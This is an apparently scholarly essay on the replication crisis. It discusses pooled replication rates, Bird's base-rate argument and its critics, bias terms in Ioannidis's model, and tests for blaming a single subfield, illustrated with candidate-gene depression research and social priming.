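The other 21 points come from changing the test. Hou and colleagues tested whether a strategy's average return differed from zero, while Jensen and colleagues tested whether it was higher than the strategy's exposure to the stock market would predict. A strategy that buys safe companies and bets against risky ones may have an average return near zero, but most investors would expect it to lose money when the market rises. If it doesn't, its return needs explaining. Jensen and colleagues also used a statistical model that groups related factors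 into 13 themes and partially pools them.

This kind of pooling can change the conclusion about a factor. Suppose a factor seems to earn 0.40% a month, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. Its t-statistic is 1.6, so on its own the result is not statistically significant. Now suppose that factors in the same theme earn 0.30% on average, and that their true returns typically differ from this by only 0.10 points. The combined estimate is then about 0.31%, with an uncertainty of 0.09 points, which is clearly above zero. If similar factors earned nothing on average, the same data would give a combined estimate of only 0.06%, with the same uncertainty, and the factor would look worthless.

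This is also why the two sides treat the large number of factors differently. Hou and colleagues raise the bar because every additional factor that researchers have tried is another chance for a fluke. In the model used by Jensen and colleagues, an additional factor that works is evidence for related ones. The higher bar would be appropriate if researchers had tried hundreds of unrelated ideas and published the lucky ones. But if many factors are slightly different measures of the same thing, treating them as separate guesses throws information away.

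If researchers published only the luckiest version of each factor, the average for the theme would be too high, and pooling would inflate the estimate for every factor in it. Jensen and colleagues partly answer this concern by showing that most of the factors also worked in a dataset covering 93 countries, much of which the original researchers had not used. That makes it hard to dismiss the factors as flukes of American data. It doesn't make the 35% a mistake, since an investor who cares about raw returns and mostly holds large companies might reasonably prefer the earlier test.

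### Whether a pooled rate means anything

Some critics would give up pooled rates altogether. In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Buzbas and Devezer (2026) argue that averages over unlike literatures "lack a stable scientific interpretation" and cannot establish that there is a replication crisis. Their arguments include one about precision and one about meaning.

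A theory rarely specifies every detail of an experiment, so researchers have to choose the participants, materials and procedure. Some reasonable choices make success more likely than others do. Let μ be the average chance of success over all reasonable versions of the experiment, and let ρ measure how much that chance varies between versions. ρ is 0 if every version has the same chance, and 1 if each version either always succeeds or always fails.

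Suppose a project runs m replications that all share one version, picked at random. The observed success rate then varies around μ with a variance of

μ(1 − μ)[1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m].

As the project runs more replications, the first term in the brackets shrinks and the second approaches ρ, so the variance never falls below μ(1 − μ)ρ. Buzbas and Devezer compare this to reading one thermometer many times, which shows very precisely what that thermometer reads but not whether it reads too high or too low.

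With μ at 0.36, as in the 2015 project, and ρ at 0.10, the floor is 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.10, or about 0.023. Its square root is 0.15, so even an infinitely large project would typically miss the true average by about 15 percentage points. A project with 100 such replications would be only as informative as 9 independent replications, and a project with 274, the number of claims in SCORE, would be only as informative as about 10.

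These numbers describe a project that fixes one version of a study and repeats it, which, as Buzbas and Devezer acknowledge, real replication projects do not do. In 2015 each team repeated a different study and made its own choices, which is more like reading 100 thermometers once each. In that case ρ drops out of the formula and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/m. For the 97 findings in 2015, this gives the ordinary margin of error of about 10 points either way. Some of SCORE's 274 claims depend on each other because they come from the same papers. But even if all the claims in a paper always succeeded or failed together, there would still be 164 separate results, not 10.

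A larger sample doesn't remove the error that arises when everything in the sample shares something that the rest of the field lacks. Someone who retested thousands of social psychology studies would learn the replication rate of social psychology very precisely. As an estimate for social and cognitive psychology together, that rate could still be 11 percentage points too low, and retesting more social psychology studies wouldn't correct it. The same problem affects a sample from one laboratory, or one in which every study uses the same questionnaire.

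Buzbas and Devezer's real example is less convincing than the formula. Seventeen laboratories in Many Labs 4 repeated a 1994 study in which Americans who thought about their own deaths became more favourable to the author of a pro-American essay. Only one laboratory replicated the result. The laboratories used different materials and procedures. Buzbas and Devezer estimated ρ at about 0.37 from the spread in the laboratories' results, counting any effect in the expected direction as a success. Even if ρ were 0.175, the low end of their estimate, the observed success rate under the one-version model could be anywhere from 12% to 94%. They conclude that nothing can be inferred from the project about the true replication rate.

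But this estimate of ρ treats each laboratory's result as its true effect, a simplification they acknowledge. The laboratories had about 93 participants each, so chance alone would give their results a standard deviation of about 0.21, and the actual standard deviation was 0.25. About two-thirds of the variance would therefore be expected even if all 17 laboratories had the same true effect, and ρ could be much smaller than they estimate. The sizes of the effects are also more informative than the success rate. The average across the 17 laboratories was only 0.06 standard deviations, plus or minus about 0.13, compared with 1.34 in the original study. The replications leave little doubt that the effect under these conditions is far smaller than the original paper reported.

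Buzbas and Devezer make a stronger argument when they point out that pass-or-fail results can hide variation. If each paper gets one retest, 100 papers that each have a 50% chance of success will produce the same kind of results as 100 papers drawn from a field where half the findings always replicate and half never do. Researchers can't distinguish the two fields from passes and failures alone, however many papers they retest once. Sorting the papers by subfield helps because each subfield then has many results, and this is how researchers found the difference between social and cognitive psychology. To detect variation inside a subfield, they need to retest the same findings several times or look at effect sizes.

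They argue that a pooled rate is not a property of any particular result, because it combines mature areas with new ones and precise theories with vague ones. This is true, but an average can be useful without describing any individual. A country's average income is a poor guide to one household's income, and two countries with the same average can have different amounts of poverty, but the average is still a fact about the country. Likewise, the 36% is a reasonable summary of the replication results for a defined set of psychology findings. It becomes misleading when people apply it to a different mix of research or treat it as the chance that one particular finding will replicate. The newspaper reader with a sixth psychology finding would do better to use a rate for similar findings, partially pooled with the rest of psychology if there are few of them.

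Their case against the word "crisis" is weaker. They argue that a low replication rate means little unless we know what rate to expect, and they reject the usual comparison with statistical power. Buzbas and Devezer object that the 2015 project's benchmark of about 89 expected successes was too high because it relied on inflated effect estimates from the original studies. But widespread inflation of published effects is a large part of why people speak of a crisis.

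## Whether failures come from unlikely hypotheses or poor practice

In the 2015 replication project, 25% of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with 50% of the cognitive ones. Social psychologists may have done sloppier work, or they may have worked just as carefully on bolder ideas that were less likely to be true. Either explanation would produce more failures, so the replication rates alone cannot show which is right. The cause matters because rules against adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result should help a sloppy subfield but would do little for one that mostly tests wrong ideas.

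### The share of significant results that are true

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so the base rate is 10%. Their studies have 80% power, so 80 of the true hypotheses give significant results. At the usual 0.05 significance level, about 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, or 45, will give significant results by chance. Of the 125 significant results, 80 (64%) come from true hypotheses.

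In general, with base rate b, power w and significance level α:

share true = bw / [bw + (1 − b)α]

The calculation is the same as for the medical test in the debate over the pessimistic induction, with a significant result in place of a positive test.

| Base rate | Power 35% | Power 80% | Power 100% | Power 80%, level 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 14% | 17% | 62% |
| 10% | 44% | 64% | 69% | 95% |
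| 50% | 88% | 94% | 95% | 99% |

At a significance level of 0.05, roughly 95% of significant results are true only if about half the hypotheses tested are true. When few hypotheses are true, larger studies don't solve the problem, because they detect more of the true effects without reducing the number of false positives. Lowering the level to 0.005 does reduce that number, but a study then needs about 70% more participants to keep its power at 80%.

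Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives an extreme case in which a team tests 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia and only about ten are really linked. With 60% power, the team will find about six real links among some 5,000 false ones. Pollanen (2026) notes in *The Certainty Bound* that geneticists now use a significance level of 0.00000005 for searches of the whole genome. At that level the same search would almost never produce a false link, although the team would need a far larger sample to find the six real ones.

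### Bird's argument

*Understanding the Replication Crisis as a Base Rate Fallacy* (Bird, 2021) uses this arithmetic to argue that many failed replications are compatible with good science.

1. In some fields, most of the hypotheses that researchers test are false.
2. Researchers there accept results at the 0.05 level, so they accept about 5% of the false hypotheses even if they do everything properly.
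3. When false hypotheses greatly outnumber true ones, that 5% makes up a large share of all significant results.
4. Good replications of false results usually fail.
5. So a field can have many failed replications even if its original studies were well run.

The first premise needs the most evidence, and Bird defends it by looking at where hypotheses come from. Physicists searching for the Higgs boson were testing the last unverified part of an extremely well-confirmed theory, so most of them expected to find it. The trials of bapineuzumab, a proposed Alzheimer's drug, relied on a disputed theory that protein plaques cause the symptoms, and on the hope that an antibody to the plaques would help. Social psychologists often have even less theory to guide them. One team tested whether literally sitting outside a box makes people more creative. False positives can also inspire more false hypotheses.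 The researchers who proposed that "power poses" make people bolder cited an earlier finding that smiling makes people enjoy things more, and that finding has failed a replication.

Bird's main example is a careful scientist with a base rate of 10% and power of 95%. About a third of this scientist's significant results are false, well short of the 64% that failed to replicate in 2015. Pollanen gets closer by keeping the 10% base rate but assuming power of 35%. Then 44% of the original results are true, and if the replications have 75% power, 36% of them will succeed, the same share as in the 2015 project. But Pollanen chose the 10% as a plausible value, and other inputs fit nearly as well. With a base rate of 15% and power of 25%, 38% of replications would succeed.

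Nobody has a good independent estimate of the base rate. Bird warns that it would be circular to infer a low base rate from failed replications and then use it to explain them. However, the 10% comes from an analysis by Johnson and colleagues (2017) that used the 2015 replication results. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran betting markets on 44 of the studies in that project and used the prices to calculate the chance that each hypothesis was true before anyone tested it. The median was 9%, with a range of 0.7% to 66%. This method has a similar problem, because traders who suspected that researchers had adjusted their analysis would have bid down the study's price, and the lower price would have reduced the estimated base rate.

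### One base rate or many

Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, replies first that biomedical hypotheses do not share one base rate. By 1971, for example, five trials had given strong evidence that antibiotics reduce complications after colon surgery, so any later trial tested a likely hypothesis. A search of health records for any factor associated with a disease mostly tests unlikely ones. Autzen puts different base rates into the formula for four kinds of research, with power of 80% for the first three and 20% for the last.

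| Kind of research | Assumed base rate | Significant results that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with even odds | 1 in 2 | 94% |
| Meta-analysis | 1 in 4 | 84% |
| Exploratory epidemiology | 1 in 11 | 62% |
| Mass exploratory search | 1 in 1,001 | 0.4% |

Autzen took these base rates from Ioannidis, who chose them as reasonable guesses. Nobody measured them. The table therefore shows how much the answer could vary between kinds of research, and is not an estimate of how reliable each kind is.

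Bird could answer that the argument only needs a low average. Autzen agrees but points out that the average depends on how much of each kind of research a field contains, which Bird doesn't work out. For example, on the table's assumptions, 100 trials would give about 42 significant results, 40 of them true. A single search through 1,001 possible links would add about 50 more, nearly all false, lowering the share of true results to 43%.

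Pollanen argues that mixing hypotheses of different quality makes a field less reliable than its average base rate implies. With 80% power and a base rate of 10% throughout, 64% of significant results are true, but Pollanen calculates an average of only 51% for an equal mix of hypotheses with base rates of 2% and 18%. That average gives the two groups equal weight, although the better group produces nearly three times as many significant results. Counting every significant result once gives 64% again. The average base rate is therefore enough to judge the field as a whole, as long as power is similar throughout. It is a poor guide to a single finding, since about 78% of the significant results in the better group are true, compared with 25% in the other.

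### Adding bias to the formula

Autzen's second reply is that Bird's model leaves out selective reporting, in which researchers try several analyses and report the ones that gave significant results. Ioannidis's 2005 model includes it through a bias term, u. This is the share of analyses that should have produced no finding but that researchers report as findings anyway. The formula becomes:

share true = b[w + u(1 − w)] / {b[w + u(1 − w)] + (1 − b)[α + u(1 − α)]}

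The exploratory epidemiology in Autzen's table has 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Without bias, researchers get 80 true positives and 50 false ones, so 62% of their findings are true. The other 20 true and 950 false hypotheses give non-significant results. If u, the share of these results reported as findings anyway, is 10%, researchers report another 2 true and 95 false findings. Only 82 of their 227 findings, or 36%, are then true. If u is 30%, the share falls to 20%. The randomised trial's share of true findings falls less, from 94% to 85% when u is 10%, because there are fewer false hypotheses to misreport.

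Bias of this size is possible. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* (2016) reports that researchers who keep checking their data and stop collecting it once the result is significant can raise their false positive rate from 5% to 22–29%. That corresponds to a u of roughly 18–25%, though only for researchers who always work this way.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, object that the result depends largely on the bias term. Even the "minimal" level of 10% greatly weakens every study. With that much bias, findings in the epidemiology example would be only 50% likely to be true even if the study were large enough to eliminate chance errors. They also point out that, in Ioannidis's examples, only research with a base rate of at least 50% produced findings that were more than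 50% likely to be true. Ioannidis (2007) replied that most non-randomised research would probably stay below 50% even without bias. Whether it does depends on power as well as the base rate. In Autzen's table, findings from unbiased exploratory epidemiology are 62% likely to be true, but this would fall to 29% if power were 20%.

### Two fields with one replication rate

Unlikely hypotheses and poor practice can produce the same replication rate. Suppose that in a bold field, 10% of the hypotheses tested are true and there is no bias. In a sloppy field, 30% are true, but researchers turn 24% of their non-significant results into significant ones. Original studies in both fields have 35% power, and replications have 75%.

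We could tell the two fields apart if researchers preregistered their studies, which means publicly fixing the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data. Preregistration would change nothing in the bold field, but researchers in the sloppy field would report fewer positive results, and those results would replicate more often.

| | Bold field | Sloppy field |
|---|---|---|
| Significant results that are true | 44% | 44% |
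| Replication rate | 36% | 36% |
| Share of tests reported as significant | 8% | 35% |
| The same share, with preregistration | 8% | 14% |
| Replication rate, with preregistration | 36% | 58% |

Comparisons between real fields are harder to interpret because researchers and journals also leave non-significant results unpublished. Bird argues that this alone cannot create a false positive. But it can make a literature look far more successful than the research behind it, even in the bold field.

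### Preregistered and ordinary studies

The largest gap comes from registered reports, where a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) checked whether psychology papers supported their first hypothesis. Of 152 ordinary papers, 96% did, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons in psychology that found smaller gaps. In one, 64% of preregistered studies had positive results, compared with 79% of others. In the other, the figures were 48% and 66%.

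Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias, fewer inflated false positives, or both could plausibly explain the gap. A defender of Bird could accept only the publication bias explanation. But if only 8% of tests in the bold field are significant, researchers must run about twelve tests for every one they publish to produce a literature that is 96% positive. Few laboratories could run that many separate experiments, though they could easily run that many analyses of the same data. Choosing which of those analyses to publish is the selective reporting that Autzen describes.

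The 44% of registered reports with positive results is also hard to reconcile with a base rate of 10%. At the 0.05 level, 95% of false hypotheses should give non-significant results. Since 56% of the registered reports were not positive, at most 59% of their hypotheses were false, so at least 41% were true. Allowing for the small sample lowers this minimum to about 30%. The same figures imply that no more than about 7% of the positive registered reports should be false. Psychologists may choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true for registered reports, in which case the base rate elsewhere is lower. Otherwise, Bird's first premise looks too pessimistic for psychology.

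In medicine the evidence is more mixed. Autzen cites Kaplan and Irvin's comparison of large heart-disease trials funded by one American public agency. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 57% found a benefit, compared with 8% of 25 preregistered trials published later. Autzen takes this as evidence of selective reporting, since preregistering a trial does not make its hypothesis less likely to be true. But the later trials may have tested less promising treatments, and a success rate of 8% suggests that few of those treatments worked. The comparison therefore also gives Bird some support.

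The Replication Index blog post *Why Most Published Clinical Trials Are Not False (Ioannidis & Trikalinos, 2007)* (2025) describes a study that found little sign of unlikely hypotheses or poor practice in trials from large meta-analyses. The trials' estimated power averaged about 30%, and researchers had reported only slightly more significant results than that power would predict. If about 30% of all the trials gave significant results without any bias, at most one significant result in eight could be false.

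### P values and repeated findings

The spread of P values can also help distinguish the bold field from the sloppy one. When researchers honestly test a false hypothesis, every P value is equally likely, so a fifth of the significant ones will fall between 0.04 and 0.05. The share is smaller when the hypothesis is true. The bold field should therefore have no more than about a fifth of its significant P values in that range, however many non-significant results go unpublished. The sloppy field could have many more, especially if its researchers stop as soon as they get a P value below 0.05.

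van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, examined the strength of results from about 180,000 studies in 16 collections. In samples of published papers and trial registries, they estimated that a non-significant result was between 8% and 56% as likely to appear as a significant one. Beyond the threshold, stronger results became steadily rarer, with no obvious sign of the sloppy field's pile-up. This suggests that hiding results is common, but it doesn't rule out adjusted analyses, because a researcher who pushes a result over the threshold also leaves a gap below it.

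They also reject Bird and Ioannidis's division of hypotheses into true and false, since few effects are exactly zero. In their model, many failed replications involve real effects that the studies were too small to detect reliably. After correcting for unpublished results, they estimate that at least 96% of significant results in each collection have the right direction, but that an exact repeat would be significant again only 58% to 78% of the time. Low power can also make real effects fail to replicate in the older model. *Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* calculates that if half of hypotheses are true and power is 50%, 91% of significant results would be true but only 58% would replicate.

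Weak effects don't seem to explain all the failures. For the original claims in SCORE, the model from van Zwet and colleagues predicts that 73% of significant results would replicate in studies of the same size. SCORE's replications were mostly larger, yet they succeeded for only 49% of papers and 55% of claims. Either the original studies had a bias that the model leaves out, such as bias from adjusted analyses, or conditions differed between the originals and the replications. Van Zwet and colleagues limit their optimism to research that nobody has good reason to distrust.

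Papers that report an effect more than once are also evidence against a pure base-rate explanation. With a base rate of 10% and power of 80%, one significant result makes a hypothesis 64% likely to be true, and a second independent one makes it 97% likely. Findings that the original researchers had already repeated should therefore replicate much more often in independent studies than findings reported once. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* found that they replicated no more often. Selective reporting would explain this, because researchers who can produce one false positive this way can produce another. The repeats were "conceptual", meaning they tested the same idea with different methods, so each may have added less support than an exact repeat would.

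### Replication by prior plausibility

If failures come from unlikely hypotheses, findings that seemed plausible beforehand should replicate more often. Wilson and Wixted (2018), in *The Prior Odds of Testing a True Effect in Cognitive and Social Psychology*, estimated from the 2015 data that social psychologists had tested fewer true hypotheses than cognitive psychologists, which they suggest might explain the gap between the two subfields. Their method counts replications that came out in the opposite direction from the original as a sign of false positives. Replication Index's *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* argues that the method relies on a false assumption. Weak real effects make reversals harder to interpret, because a study of an effect half the size of its standard error will get the direction wrong about 31% of the time.

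A link between plausibility and replication would not show whether unlikely hypotheses or poor practice cause the failures, because bias also does more damage when the base rate of true hypotheses is low. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, conclude from a statistical model that the base rate matters more than poor practices do. But a model cannot establish the base rate in a real field. Retesting hypotheses that experts had rated as likely before seeing any results would be more informative. If half of them were true and the original studies had 80% power, 94% of the significant results should be true, so a high failure rate in adequately large replications would point to poor practice.

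### Whether a bold field is still at fault

Even if Bird were right about the cause, a critic could still fault a field for publishing improbable findings as established facts, however well its researchers ran each study. Bird partly agrees, and suggests that using the 0.05 significance level might be a questionable practice of the whole community. Researchers benefit from it because a stricter level would require larger studies and leave them with fewer publications.

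The critic's reply is strongest where people could have known a finding was doubtful, as traders in the prediction markets often did. Dreber and colleagues suggest that the low base rate may reflect top journals' preference for surprising findings. If so, editors are partly responsible for the unlikely hypotheses and should ask for stronger evidence when they favor them.

Testing unlikely ideas is not a fault in itself. Wilson and Wixted regard risky research as neither better nor worse than safe research, and a field that tested only safe ideas would miss discoveries. The harm from a false positive depends on how the field treats first positive results. It does little damage if researchers present it as tentative and somebody retests it before others rely on it. A field that wants to publish unlikely findings should also publish attempts to replicate them, but Bird notes that the journal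 that published Bem's precognition experiments declined to publish failed replications of them.

The stakes are higher in medicine, where patients may suffer side effects from a useless drug and miss out on one that works. Bird therefore favours a stricter significance level for clinical trials, but thinks social psychologists could reasonably keep their methods and trust single results less. If a hypothesis starts with a 10% chance of being true, one well-run study with a significant result would justify a second study, but not yet inclusion in a textbook as fact.

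## When a subfield can be separated from its discipline

After any failure, a defender of a discipline can say that the bad work came from one subfield and was never typical. Because subfields have vague boundaries, the defender can redraw them each time. The defender might blame a failed finding about subtle hints on research into subtle hints, then, when a finding about willpower fails, blame a wider group of "flashy" studies. Eventually the discipline contains only findings that have not failed yet, so its perfect record is no evidence that the discipline is reliable.

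Philosophers call this the "no true Scotsman" move, after an example from Antony Flew. A man insists that no Scotsman would commit a certain crime. When he learns that a Scotsman has committed it, he answers that no *true* Scotsman would. Evidence could disprove his first claim but not his second, because he decides who counts as a true Scotsman after seeing what they have done.

Some subfields are less reliable than the rest of their discipline, so the discipline's defenders are sometimes right to separate the two. Readers who distrust a whole discipline because of one bad subfield will reject good research.

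### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group of cases whose track record somebody uses to judge a particular case. Every case belongs to many such classes, and their records may conflict. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. Both figures are correct in his example, but an Englishman with consumption would reach opposite conclusions about living there depending on which one he used.

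The newspaper reader with a sixth psychology finding has the same problem. SCORE's replication rate for psychology was 49%, but social psychology's rate in the 2015 project was 25%, and the rate for experiments on the finding's exact topic might be different again. A narrower class usually resembles the finding more closely but contains fewer retests, and the narrowest contains only the finding itself, which nobody has retested. Partial pooling helps when a class has few retests, but somebody still has to choose the classes.

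Anyone who singles out a subfield after seeing the results can find a bad one where none exists. Suppose researchers retest ten findings from each of a discipline's 20 subfields, and every finding has a 50% chance of replicating. There is about a two-thirds chance that at least one subfield will have no more than two successes. A defender of the discipline could blame that subfield for the discipline's failures, although its next ten findings would be as likely to replicate as any other subfield's.

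### Five tests for a bad subfield

A defender who wants to separate a bad subfield from its discipline should be able to show five things.

1. People can draw the subfield's boundary without knowing which results failed.
2. Some feature of the subfield's methods explains the failures.
3. The difference between the subfield and its neighbours appears in fresh data.
4. Work outside the boundary does clearly better.
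5. The fault does not come from journals, training or incentives that the whole discipline shares.

The example of the 20 equal subfields shows why an independent boundary and fresh data are required. The boundary stops the defender from moving failures out of the discipline one by one. Fresh data help distinguish an unreliable subfield from an unlucky one, because a subfield that did badly by chance will usually do better the next time.

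A subfield's boundary can be drawn independently of the replication results and still be arbitrary. Papers by authors whose surnames begin with M might have a low replication rate in two projects in a row, but that wouldn't justify separating them from the rest of psychology. A good explanation for the failures makes luck a less likely cause and shows which untested findings deserve suspicion. If tiny samples caused the failures, for example, the subfield's few large studies may be reliable.

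A subfield can be separated from its discipline only if work in the rest of the discipline is more reliable. Otherwise the whole discipline is failing, and people have only noticed the failure in the subfield.

The test about shared causes is the hardest to apply, since all the subfields in a discipline share something. Suppose every journal in a discipline rejects null results. The subfield with the smallest studies will publish the most false positives, and it might pass the other four tests. But its neighbours would be producing false positives for the same reason, at a lower rate. The best evidence against a shared cause is a neighbouring subfield that does well under the same conditions, because it shows that those conditions alone don't produce the failures.

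If the claim fails for lack of an independent boundary or fresh data, there is little reason to think the bad subfield exists. If it fails only because the rest of the discipline shares the cause of the subfield's problems, the subfield may be exactly as bad as the defender says, but the discipline cannot treat those problems as the subfield's alone.

### Candidate genes for depression

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in people's liability to depression. In the 1990s, reading DNA was expensive, so researchers picked a few "candidate" genes that might matter and checked whether people with depression were more likely to carry particular versions of them. The favourite was a gene that helps control serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Early results were promising but did not replicate consistently. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues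 offered an explanation, reporting that the short version of this gene made people more vulnerable to depression after stressful events. Their paper had more than 8,000 citations by 2018. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links with depression by 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*.

Once the technology became cheaper, other geneticists stopped guessing which variants mattered and turned to genome-wide association studies. In these studies, researchers test millions of variants across the genome and accept only those that pass a very strict significance level.

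The two approaches are easy to tell apart, because a paper's methods section shows whether the researchers picked a gene beforehand or searched the genome. In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) retested the 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten depression papers between 1991 and 2016, regardless of what those papers had found. They registered their main analyses in advance.

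Candidate-gene studies failed because they were far too small. The strongest variant in the largest genome-wide study of depression at the time raised the odds of the illness by only 4.4%. Border and colleagues report that a study would need about 34,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The median study of how candidate genes interact with the environment had 345 participants. A study of that size would have about a 6% chance of detecting even this variant, barely above the 5% false positive rate. To reach significance, such a study would have to overestimate the effect about sevenfold.

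Selective publication then filled the literature with such overestimates. In a review of 103 interaction studies from 2000 to 2009, 96% of the new findings were significant, compared with 27% of the replication attempts. The replications that found no effect had larger samples than those that found one.

The new data came from 621,214 people. Border and colleagues tested the most-studied variant in each of 16 genes against eight measures of depression, 128 tests in all. One result passed their threshold for significance, and the effect was tiny. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 0.4 such results on average. They also ran 512 tests of whether stress or hardship changed a variant's effect, and none passed, although chance might have produced one or two. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

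Meta-analyses of the published studies had given a very different impression. By 2013, they covered 26 candidate genes and had found significant effects for seven. Five of those seven are among the genes that Border and colleagues retested without success. The meta-analyses had combined the studies' biases along with their data, so they could not replace a new test.

Defenders of the interaction studies objected to how the new study measured stress. In *Large Sample Sizes Cannot Compensate for Mismeasured Environments in Gene-by-Environment Research*, Vrshek-Schallhorn and colleagues cited an estimate that questionnaires capture only 16% of the variation that careful interviews do. They added that different kinds of stress may interact with a gene in opposite directions, so combining them would hide both effects.

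Border, Johnson and colleagues (2019) replied in *Measurement Error Cannot Account for Failed Replications of Historic Candidate Gene-by-Environment Hypotheses*. They simulated data with that much error in the measures of both stress and depression, and still had more than a 90% chance of detecting interactions that were modest by the standards of the older literature. The real data also showed strong effects of stress. For example, physical or sexual abuse in childhood raised the odds of depression by about 66%. Measures good enough to detect this are unlikely to have hidden large genetic effects.

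They also described how the hypothesis had changed. In the 1990s, researchers expected common variants to have substantial effects on their own. After those findings failed to replicate, the effects supposedly depended on stress, and later on the right kind of stress measured in the right way. Each revision was reasonable to test, but a hypothesis that grows more complicated after every failure starts to resemble the "no true Scotsman" fallacy.

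Genome-wide studies did not look much better at first. When Border and colleagues tried to replicate the 16 strongest variants from the large genome-wide study in a separate sample, only three passed. The median chance of detecting these variants was only 14%, and the researchers had calculated that between two and seven should pass, so the low success rate alone was not a good reason to dismiss the approach. Geneticists later used larger samples to link 102 variants to depression, and 87 of these were significant again among 1.3 million other people.

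Other genome-wide research also has a good record. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* reports that 155 of 181 attempts to replicate links with disease among Europeans succeeded. In the 168 cases where the researchers could calculate power, they expected 149 successes and got 147. O'Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, found that 85% of 6,289 earlier results passed the same strict threshold again in a large British dataset. The rate was 95% for measurements such as blood pressure and 58% for diseases. It varied widely between diseases, from 94% for heart disease to 56% for asthma and 53% for eczema. Some of the failures probably reflect loose diagnoses or low power rather than false discoveries.

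Genome-wide research is much more reliable than candidate-gene research, but it has flaws. In *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, Palmer and Pe'er (2017) looked at 332 genome-wide papers and found that most did not report enough information for anyone to evaluate their replication rates. Findings in the rest replicated less often than expected, partly because authors had overstated how many people they used to retest each variant.

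Candidate-gene and genome-wide researchers both compete for grants and jobs and benefit from publishing positive results. Genome-wide researchers got more reliable results under these pressures by pooling their samples, using a stricter significance threshold and usually including a replication in the original paper. The shared pressures probably made candidate-gene research worse, but they cannot fully explain its failures.

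Candidate-gene research on depression is therefore a bad subfield, but its failure is no reason to doubt that depression is partly genetic. Matthew Keller, the senior researcher on the 2019 study, stressed in University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through very many variants with tiny effects. The bad subfield should also be defined by its method rather than by the illness, since candidate genes for schizophrenia have done badly too.

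Newer evidence does link one of the 18 genes to depression. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people who had depression with 4.4 million who did not. The gene with the strongest link was DRD2, which affects how the brain responds to dopamine and was on the old list. But 1,568 of the 18,737 genes in this analysis had a significant link, so 18 genes picked at random would probably include one or two of them. They would be much less likely to include the strongest one, so the biological reasoning behind the old list may have had some value. The large effects in the old papers are still wrong. Even scores that add up the effects of variants across the genome explain at most 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression.

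### Social priming

Priming means exposing people to something that influences what they do next without their intending it. In a famous 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, people who had unscrambled sentences containing words about old age then walked more slowly down a corridor. Scientific American's *Psychology Receives Challenge to Clean Up Its Act* gives another example, in which people did better on general-knowledge questions after listing the attributes of a typical professor.

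In early 2012 another team reported that it could not replicate the walking result. Replication Index's *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017) recounts that the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman had featured the experiment in a popular book. In September 2012 he sent priming researchers an open letter, which Decision Science News' *Kahneman on the storm of doubts surrounding social priming research* reprints. He saw "a train wreck looming" and expected young researchers looking for jobs to suffer first. He suggested that priming might be less reliable than other experimental psychology because every study involves inventing a new situation.

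Kahneman still called himself a "general believer" in priming, and doubted that newcomers had the skill to repeat the experiments. He proposed that five established laboratories each choose a finding they trusted and have another of the five repeat it, with visits, video recordings and a promise to publish the results whatever they were. He thought four successes out of five would restore the field's reputation. The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz replied that there was no evidence that priming research was more or less replicable than other research.

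In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. In 94% of the replications the effect was smaller than in the original study, and only 17% were significant in the original direction. They found that the best predictor of success was whether an original author had joined the replication team. Of the 18 replications with an original author, 12 succeeded. Since 12 is 17% of 70, the other 52 replications must have had essentially no successes. Chance alone would produce about one success in 52 replications even if none of the effects existed.

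A believer in priming could say that the original authors have the skill Kahneman thought necessary. A sceptic could say that they have more reason to adjust an analysis, or that they choose to repeat their most solid findings. Kahneman's plan would have helped settle this by having an independent team repeat each finding while its original authors watched.

Social priming does very badly on fresh data. The sample is not random, because researchers had reasons to pick famous or doubtful findings, but only extreme selection would yield almost no independent successes from a reliable literature. Some of the failures also came from large replications. One team ran nine experiments with 1,325 people and found no sign that thoughts of romance affect spending. Two projects with many laboratories retested a 1979 finding that hostile phrases make people judge a stranger as more hostile. The first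 found an effect close to zero. The second, *A multi-site collaborative study of the hostile priming effect*, used 29 laboratories and both the original method and a new one. FORRT's *Reversals & Replications*, a catalogue of retested findings, lists the effect as "not replicated".

Social priming is hard to separate from the rest of social psychology because its boundary is unclear. Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, argue that nobody treated "social priming" as a field until the controversy created it. Sherman had edited the journal *Social Cognition* for seven years without coming across the term. Some of the failed findings are hardly social, such as the link between being primed with old age and walking speed. Social psychologists also have many priming experiments that work. In one, people are more likely to see a blurred face as threatening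 just after seeing a photograph of a Black man than after one of a white man. When defenders pointed to such results, critics answered that these did not count as social priming.

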